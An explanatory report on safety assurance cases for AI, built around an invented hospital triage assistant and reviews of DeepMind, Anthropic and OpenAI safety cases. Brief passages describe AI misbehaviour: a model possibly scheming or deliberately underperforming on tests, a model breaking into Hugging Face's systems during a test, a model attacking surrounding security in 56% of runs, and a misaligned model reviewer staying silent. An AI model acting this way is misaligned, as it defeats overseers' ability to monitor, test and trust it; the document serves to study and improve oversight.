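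In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% of the defeaters were specific about what was wrong, where it was in the case and why it mattered. Only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the tool while working on assurance cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions to the cases. Roughly 30% of the defeaters in that study came only from the model and 23% only from people, so using either alone would have missed many of them.

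These scores depend on who gives them. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) re-examines the ratings of two safety experts, who had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the experts agreed on 42 out of 75, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

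Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training software to rate defeaters, using those the experts had agreed on. It reproduced human ratings fairly well, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.84. That could save time in sorting a long list. But the software was trained to recognise defeaters that experts rate as specific and reasonable, and such a defeater can still be wrong about the system.

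Graydon and Lehman are more sceptical about using language models for assurance arguments. They found 14 works on the subject, of which 8 tested how well this worked. In one early test, researchers asked a model to find the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half. Graydon and Lehman object that the model may have seen the published answers during training, and that examples from academic papers are much smaller than real safety arguments.

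Both objections apply only partly to Viger and colleagues' study, which used industrial cases and asked the developers about the defeaters instead of matching them to an existing list. However, the study did not measure whether the systems became safer. Graydon and Lehman also suggest giving people a good checklist of defeaters, an alternative that deserves a test. If people with a checklist find as many defeaters as a model does, there is less reason to use a model. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably find more.

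Viger argues that this use of a model is fairly safe because a mistake creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of a single defeater, but a long list can create false confidence that the search was thorough. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims from an engineering project's report. The two lists covered similar core risks, but each contained defeaters that the other lacked. Neither included the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though both included its general class. Bloomfield found the exercise useful but "somewhat addictive", and warned that it can displace actual thinking and swamp the important issues.

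The hospital's author should therefore list possible defeaters before asking a model for suggestions. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful as a check after a first pass. If three-quarters of the suggestions are unhelpful, as in the original test, the author also needs time to read and discard them.

### When to stop searching

Bloomfield and Rushby stop searching for defeaters when the case is indefeasible. Rushby defines this as meaning that no new information would make us withdraw our belief in the case or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any". Some doubts may remain, as long as the case's author has examined them and is confident that they would not change the decision.

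The idea of a defeater comes from philosophers who study knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Alice's belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would drop that reason if somebody told her the clock had stopped. A hospital could be in the same position if its AI assistant happened to be safe but everyone had been persuaded of that by a faulty test.

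An obvious objection is that nobody can know when the search for defeaters is complete. Rushby replies that the criterion is valuable because it is demanding, as authors must argue that they have thought of everything. Rushby also expects it to help against reviewers who raise endless trivial objections, because a thorough case will already answer them.

This is a good reason to set a high standard, but no one can use it to judge when they have met that standard. A team with little imagination will run out of doubts early and could stop sooner than a better team. The hospital needs some sign that does not depend on one group's imagination, such as several people searching separately in different ways and finding nothing new that matters.

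Bloomfield has tried to put a number on what remains, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, tag them, release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. For defeaters, the estimate is:

> estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both lists

Suppose the head nurse finds 12 defeaters and the security manager finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 may remain. Bloomfield compared the two models and estimated about 70 defeaters in all, and about 30 when counting only the most important ones. Bloomfield calls these figures speculative and not meaningful in themselves.

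The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. People who think alike, or language models with similar training, find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The hospital should therefore not stop looking just because the estimate is low, though it could treat a high estimate as a reason to continue.

### Writing defeaters down

A search is of little use to a later reader if the record says only "Bias in test data: resolved". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as recording who found it, what assumptions it rests on and what risk remains. They turned the criteria into a form with six questions:

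- What does the defeater attack, and how did someone find it?
- Why does it matter, and how severe is it?
- Who examined it, and with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise?
- Where in the system, and under what conditions?
- How did the team deal with it, how well does the remedy work, and what risk remains?

They tried the cards on two cases, one for a drone and one for a program that runs on strands of DNA. The drone's case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors improves its detection of other aircraft. On the card, the team explain that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and that the remedy is not available on every model of drone. They published 12 more cards, from seven systems.

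Gohar and colleagues found that some defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The form should discourage those, but it doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The drone card, for example, lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as having broken a 2-second limit, with no explanation of how. A reviewer can at least see that gap and ask about it.

Nobody has yet shown that the cards help reviewers or are worth the time they take, because the team filled in both examples itself and left user studies for later. The team also warns of "defeater hacking", in which an author fills the file with harmless defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. The hospital could reasonably keep a one-line entry for most defeaters and write a full card for each residual doubt.

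### A register for the advice line

Four entries from the invented hospital's register show the possible final states:

| Defeater | What it attacks | What the investigation found | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor left out recordings that its software could not transcribe | The vendor's test report | The hospitals that supplied the recordings sent 20,000, and the report covers 20,000 | Refuted |
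| A call whose line drops is neither sorted nor handed over | The step that says a call can take only two routes | True of about 5 calls in 1,000. The telephone system now puts these calls in the emergency queue, and a nurse rings back | Removed by changing the system |
| The vendor's recordings contain no calls in which a relative speaks for the patient | The step from recorded calls to live calls | True, and the silent trial included only 90 such emergency calls. The top claim now covers only adults who ring about themselves | Removed by changing the claim |
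| Nobody can ring back a caller whose line drops and whose number is withheld | The claim that a nurse reaches everyone whose line drops | True, but rare | Residual doubt |

Each change affected other parts of the case. Sending dropped calls to the emergency queue also sends more non-emergency calls there, about 98 in 1,000 instead of 93. This is still within the limit of 100, but leaves little room for the next change.

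Narrowing the claim also reduced the number of calls that count towards the silent trial. The assistant now asks callers at the start whether they are ringing about themselves, and passes them to a nurse if they are not. This excludes the 90 emergency calls from relatives and leaves 1,410. With no misses among those, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.1 in 1,000, just over the limit, so the hospital has to run the trial for about 12 more days to get back to 1,500 calls.

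The residual doubt arose from the repair for dropped lines. The assistant now asks anyone with a withheld number to give one first, but the line may drop before they answer. About seven or eight emergency calls drop in six months, and one caller in 50 withholds their number. Even if every dropped caller with a withheld number were cut off before giving one, the hospital would fail to reach only about one emergency patient every three years. The top claim would still count that patient as correctly sorted, because the call is in the emergency queue. The author therefore has to state this risk separately, or the director will not see it.

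## Having the case reviewed independently

The clinical safety officer at the invented hospital wrote the register of defeaters and decided when to close each entry. Before the medical director relies on those decisions, someone with no stake in them should try to overturn them. The hospital gives this task to a safety engineer from another hospital who had no part in choosing or testing the assistant.

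Even a conscientious author leaves out what seems too obvious to write down. An outside reviewer doesn't know what everyone at the hospital takes for granted, and has to ask. An outside reviewer can also start by trying to show that the system is not safe to deploy. Six reviewers describe doing this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and they took the approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

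### What to do first, and what to ask for

A reviewer who starts with the author's list of hazards will probably think of the same hazards. The six reviewers therefore advise considering how the system could cause harm, and where the case is weakest, before reading the developer's views. Members of a review team should also read the case alone before discussing it.

After that first reading, the reviewer establishes which decision the case supports and which system it describes. The reviewer then checks the logic, followed by the evidence and the remaining doubts, and finally any confidence figures.

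Besides the case file, the reviewer needs a description of the system and its surroundings, the hazard analysis behind the case, and people who can answer questions. If some evidence is secret, the developer should at least state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

At the hospital, the summary of the silent trial lists no misses in 1,500 emergency calls. The reviewer asks for the daily log and finds that the vendor replaced the speech-to-text software after the first 1,000. The clinical safety officer had seen the vendor's notice about the update but took it for routine maintenance. Only the last 500 calls tested the system that the director is about to authorise. With no misses in 500 calls, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6 in 1,000, three times the limit. The hospital deletes recordings after 30 days,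 so it can't replay most of the earlier calls through the new software. It decides to have the vendor restore the old software and to collect another 500 emergency calls, which would take two months, rather than collect another 1,000 with the new software, which would take four.

### Four months of work on one safety case

The six reviewers had examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. This is the case that the fictional robotics firm tried to reuse. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to do such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

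Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months across the group. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. After some background reading, each read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts. Together they then checked its purpose, scope and logic, built a model of the system, and brainstormed how harm might occur, working out four possibilities in detail. They weighed the evidence and looked for counter-examples to the theory behind it. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases.

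The reviewers could not establish what the case was for. DeepMind cited it in the document that accompanied the model's release, but described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory, so the case may have supported a decision or been research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was research, some of their criticisms concern things DeepMind never set out to do.

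The scope was also unclear. The top claim covered severe harm of every kind, while most of the text was about scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. It provided no model of the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its memory and tools. The claim was about "internal deployment", which might mean deployment within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

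One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They cited two accidents as evidence against the premise, both at companies where nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The first falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so their objection rests mainly on the second.

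The reviewers rated the test results in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they thought probabilities would be too subjective. The results moderately confirmed that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed the wider claim that it lacked abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

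The three counter-cases attack different supports of the argument:

- **The tests.** They do not rule out that the model deliberately underperformed. They also record behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the claim is that an ability is absent.
- **Human oversight.** The case does not specify what the oversight consists of, and an AI system can produce far more work than people can check.
- **Evidence about the product alone.** Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about how an organisation works, and the case contains none.

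DeepMind could answer much of the first two with better tests and a fuller description. Answering the third would require it to open its management to inspection, which is a much larger request.

The main limit of the review was that the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers therefore could not distinguish work DeepMind had not done from work it had not published, and they spent time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and regarded its gaps as typical of the field.

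The reviewers noticed many of the problems on the first reading, once they pooled their notes. A hospital that cannot spare four person-months could therefore learn a lot by having several people each spend a day reading the case alone. The later work turned vague doubts into specific defeaters, though some early doubts never became defeaters. One was whether DeepMind was arguing that the model was unable to cause harm or that people would stop it.

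### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has had much closer contact with a developer. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed parts of them since 2025. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6.

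The next review covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and what had happened in the months since the model's release supported it.

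A reviewer should judge the quality of the case separately from the safety of the system, as METR did. An authority who signs a poor case for a safe system is relying on luck or on evidence that isn't in the file. METR also published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for expected corrections. With both published, a developer that corrects its report cannot then present the original as sound.

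In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed this difference. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

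METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying she thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

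Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis. METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic already met the threshold in July, but Anthropic did not concede this.

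### When the key evidence is secret

On the same day as its review of the August report, METR published its own measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

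METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which gives a speedup of 1.9 in the main analysis and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other methods. Someone with only the published figures could reasonably believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR's narrower conclusion depends on its judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

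METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter more for this reason, because another expert with the same documents might have disagreed. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to show the committee the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

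The public still learns from such a review what a well-informed group believes, and that the company did not simply assess its own work, but the review doesn't let anyone catch the reviewer's mistakes. Readers can tolerate this in financial auditing because published standards set out what an auditor must check. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is premature to talk of "auditing" that risk, and the evidence itself should be public.

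Redactions do less damage when the conclusion does not depend on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. Every reviewer should have the right to make or refuse such a statement. The person who signs should see the full evidence even when the public cannot. If the company behind the hospital's language model showed its test results only to an outside reviewer, the medical director would be relying on that reviewer's word, and the case should record this as a residual doubt.

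### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Control over access and over the text mattered more than money, and it varied a good deal within about two months. The table below compares the November assessment with two earlier pieces of work. One is a test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised in September. The other is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report.

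| Work | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
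| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

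Critics think the problem extends beyond contract terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

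Some of what happened during the November assessment supports Gyges. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic, though they declined it and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. But METR published findings that embarrassed the company, which a captured reviewer would have avoided. METR did this knowing it could lose access in future for criticising redactions.

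Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models can do little without access to them, so it depends on the developers even if they pay it nothing. Only a law, or a contract that the developer cannot end at will, would remove that dependence.

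The hospital can do better because it is the customer. The medical director, not the clinical safety officer, should choose the reviewer, and the hospital should pay an agreed fee whatever the verdict. The purchase contract can require the vendor to give the reviewer access, so that the vendor cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome question. The case's author may correct factual errors in the draft report, but the final report should go straight to the medical director. These arrangements do not ensure that a reviewer is diligent. Outside scrutiny of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft failed before a fatal fire in 2006.

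### Review time and release dates

DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The external review took three months, so even if it had begun the day the case was published, its findings would have been useful for about a month. The reviewers actually published them almost a year after the case.

METR's reviews had a similar problem. The review of the February 2026 report appeared in May, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the review nor the report applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The review of the August report came out about 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. By then it is too late for a reviewer to prevent the model from being used, though the review can still improve the next report.

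Reviewers can start earlier instead of working faster, since ten working days with a model leave little time to discover that a test measured the wrong thing. If the hospital had appointed its reviewer at the beginning of the silent trial, the software change would have been discovered within days, and the two extra months of calls would have been unnecessary. But a reviewer who comments on the design for six months starts to share responsibility for it, so the hospital could have one person follow the project and ask another, who has seen none of it, to read the finished case.

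### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long case in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for a first review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in the chapter on whether Claude models might be misaligned. If that chapter missed a misalignment, the Claude model reviewing it could be misaligned in the same way and fail to report it, so its approval is weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them.

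The studies by Viger and colleagues measured whether models can raise reasonable objections to parts of a case, and developers accepted about a quarter of the objections. A reviewer also has to notice what is missing and decide whether the whole case holds. To test whether a model can do this, the hospital could plant ten faults in a copy of its case, for instance by deleting a side-claim or quoting a result from the wrong version of the software. It should also give the model a clean copy. A model that finds eight of the ten faults but raises forty objections to the clean copy would take up more of the reviewer's time than it saved.

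However, planted faults are ones somebody has already thought of, and they are all within the case. The real fault at the hospital was in the trial log, so no model could have found it from the case file. A model with access to the log might have found it sooner than the engineer did.

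## Making the decision: who authorises, and what they may decide

The invented hospital's medical director receives the reviewer's report after the two extra months of trial. The assistant has now sorted 1,500 emergency calls without a miss, all with the same speech-to-text software. But callers may still tell a machine less than they told the nurses in the trial. The director must decide what the hospital may do with the assistant while that doubt remains.

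### Five possible decisions

The director can sign or refuse, but there is a good deal of room in between.

| Decision | What it allows | When it would suit the advice line |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Everything in the top claim, for the period it states | The case meets the criterion and no significant doubt is left |
| Authorise with conditions | Use within stated limits | The case holds only when three nurses are on duty |
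| Authorise in stages | A limited use now, with a new decision before each wider one | Only live calls can settle a doubt |
| Send back | Nothing yet | The file does not show whether the assistant meets the criterion |
| Refuse | Nothing, and the hospital drops the proposal in this form | The assistant fails the criterion, or the hospital cannot run it safely |

A condition protects callers only if it limits the assistant from the first day, as "No live calls with fewer than three nurses on duty" does. A promise such as "The vendor will test regional accents by March" doesn't protect someone who rings in February. Such promises are tempting because they let the launch go ahead, but the hospital has less leverage to enforce them once the assistant is in use.

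Authorising the assistant in stages would suit the doubt about whether callers will speak openly to a machine. In a first stage, the assistant could speak to every caller and suggest a queue, and a nurse could then speak to the caller immediately and choose the queue. If callers hold things back from the assistant, the nurse will find out within minutes. This stage would be safe but expensive, because the line takes about seven eligible calls an hour, day and night, and the hospital would need temporary nurses. It would also have to be long. One month would bring about 250 emergency calls, and even with no misses the true miss rate could be as high as 12 in 1,000, six times the limit. Six months would give about as much evidence as the silent trial did.

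The first stage cannot show what happens when no nurse is about to come on the line, such as whether callers hang up because the assistant reassured them. A second stage could therefore let the assistant sort one call in ten by itself, which would include about 150 emergencies in six months. If it missed 2 in 100 of those, that would be three patients, as many as the top claim allows across the whole line. The small number of calls limits the harm, but it also means the stage will reveal only fairly common faults. The callers in that tenth would also run ten times the risk that the nurses' callers do, without having chosen it.

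Each stage should end on a fixed date unless the director signs the next one. Otherwise a pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Sending a case back is the right response to a gap in the evidence, but repeated resubmission can raise the chance that an unsafe system is approved by mistake. Suppose the director would wrongly approve an unsafe system one time in 20. If the author submits essentially the same case five times and the director judges it afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval is 23%. The director should therefore list what has to change and not read the case again until those changes are made.

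Refusal also has to be a real possibility. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides on models that could cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend other conditions or stronger safeguards. None of these is a plain refusal, although the executives who receive the advice can refuse. The group is also supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible for small defects, but advisers who only work out what would make a release acceptable may never discuss whether it should happen at all.

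### Accepting a risk that other people run

According to the case file, the remaining risk is up to three emergency callers in the wrong queue every six months and a rare dropped call that nobody can return. The director has to decide whether the hospital should expose its callers to this risk. That depends partly on matters outside the safety argument, such as how many patients a faster first assessment would help and what else the money could buy.

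It also depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose the long wait for an assessment now harms one patient a month (another invented figure). If the director had signed at once, with only 500 valid calls, the miss rate could have been as high as 6 in 1,000. That would mean three missed emergencies in two months, when the nurses would have missed one. The two extra months of trial therefore harmed two patients to avoid at most two extra missed emergencies, and probably fewer.

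The delay is hard to justify on these figures alone, but there are still two good reasons for it. The hospital fixed its criterion beforehand so that nobody could argue it away under pressure, and it could have shortened the wait by hiring temporary nurses. If the consequences of a delay really are too serious and there is no other remedy, the director can make an exception, but should call it one. Those consequences may justify accepting more risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is small.

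AI developers differ in how they treat benefits. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 requires the company's regular risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how the company complies with new laws, commits it to releasing a model only if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, whatever the benefits.

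A company that weighs risks against its own estimate of its product's benefits can justify almost any risk. A fixed risk limit avoids this, but only if somebody sets it. OpenAI's older framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The hospital avoids both problems by setting a limit that applies whatever the benefits, and weighing benefits only for systems that meet it.

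Competition can give a developer a safety argument against delay. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them alone.

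The argument is coherent and may be correct, but every developer can make it by pointing to the others. Anthropic partly guards against this. When the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. However, the official who interprets the policy is also one of the two people who would otherwise make the decision alone, and so has considerable say in whether this extra approval is required.

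### Who decides, who can block and who bears the harm

In the US government, the authorising official usually works for the agency that will run the system. NIST's guidance lets this official delegate the preparation but not the acceptance of risk. This means the public can hold one person responsible, and the agency suffers some of the harm if the system fails. The main complaint is that the process is slow, because officials wait for several separate reviews. In January 2026 the Pentagon set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements for AI projects, and it listed authorisations to operate among the obstacles. A waiver saves time but doesn't reduce the risk, and whoever grants one accepts that risk without an assurance case to read.

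At AI companies, executives make the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive or a designee accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision, while the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group because it has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

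At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together. They see internal reviewers' comments before deciding, but they tell the board and the trust only after approving the report, unless competitors were a major reason for the decision. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, an internal governance body likewise decides whether a safety case is adequate before general release.

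The people who would suffer most are outside these companies. OpenAI's older framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its document for regulators, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would not meet the first definition but would be four times the death threshold in the second. "The risk of severe harm is sufficiently low" therefore means something quite different depending on which document the executive has in mind. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

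A regulator can decide on behalf of the people at risk, and does not profit from the release. Britain's safety regulator for gas networks can withhold approval in advance, but nobody in the EU can block a general-purpose AI model before its release. The European Commission can, however, evaluate a model and require the company to restrict it or take it off the market. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the company, but the subsidiary is still part of OpenAI.

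The US federal government was working on its own process for evaluating models before release when OpenAI decided to slow the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in early August that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would see their models. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying a release.

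| System | Who decides | Who else can block it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government computer system | A senior official, usually of the agency that runs it | The official's superiors | The agency and the people who depend on it |
| OpenAI model | The chief executive or a designated person | The board, by reversing the decision | People outside the company |
| Anthropic model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, when competitors are a major reason | People outside the company |
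| British gas network | The operator, once the regulator accepts its case | The regulator, beforehand | The public |
| General-purpose model in the EU | The company | The European Commission, mainly afterwards | The public |

Regulators usually know less about the system than its maker does. People also blame them more for accidents than for delays, so they may refuse too often. The hospital is more like the government agency in the table. Its director knows the advice line well and will have to face the families if it fails, but callers still bear the physical harm.

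### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's decision on its Astra models shows how one of these arrangements works under pressure. In the summer of 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI concluded after only a few days of tests that it could not rule this out.

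The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted development only partly, pausing the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and letting other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The two-week pause was a response to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

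Some of OpenAI's new rules default to the safer option. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The hospital could copy this approach. A nurse who can't tell whether the assistant is faulty should be able to switch it off before investigating.

The standard for release was less settled. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By 18 August 2026 it had not yet done so, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI released the model sixteen days later. The general test, that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, already existed, and it would be unfair to expect rules from 2023 to anticipate every safeguard.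 But OpenAI was working out what the test required for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release, which is what fixing a criterion in advance is supposed to prevent.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which prepares such decisions. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. The company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that an internal report on the safeguards informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that they were sufficient for a public launch. Under the framework,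 "leadership" means the chief executive or a designated person, so the public cannot tell from this phrase which of them decided.

The decision was an authorisation in stages, with conditions:

- **Hacking abilities.** Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first. Access for verified defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, was to follow.
- **Monitoring.** An automated system reads the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation. It cannot pause some requests that outside software sends, because it cannot link them into one conversation.
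- **Suspicious accounts.** For users whom OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests.

The first condition makes a large difference. In OpenAI's tests, Astra under its standard settings completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the restriction also prevents some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences, a drawback that OpenAI acknowledged.

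OpenAI had good evidence for some of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to get round the full set of safeguards, and none found a method serious enough to meet the agreed criteria. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

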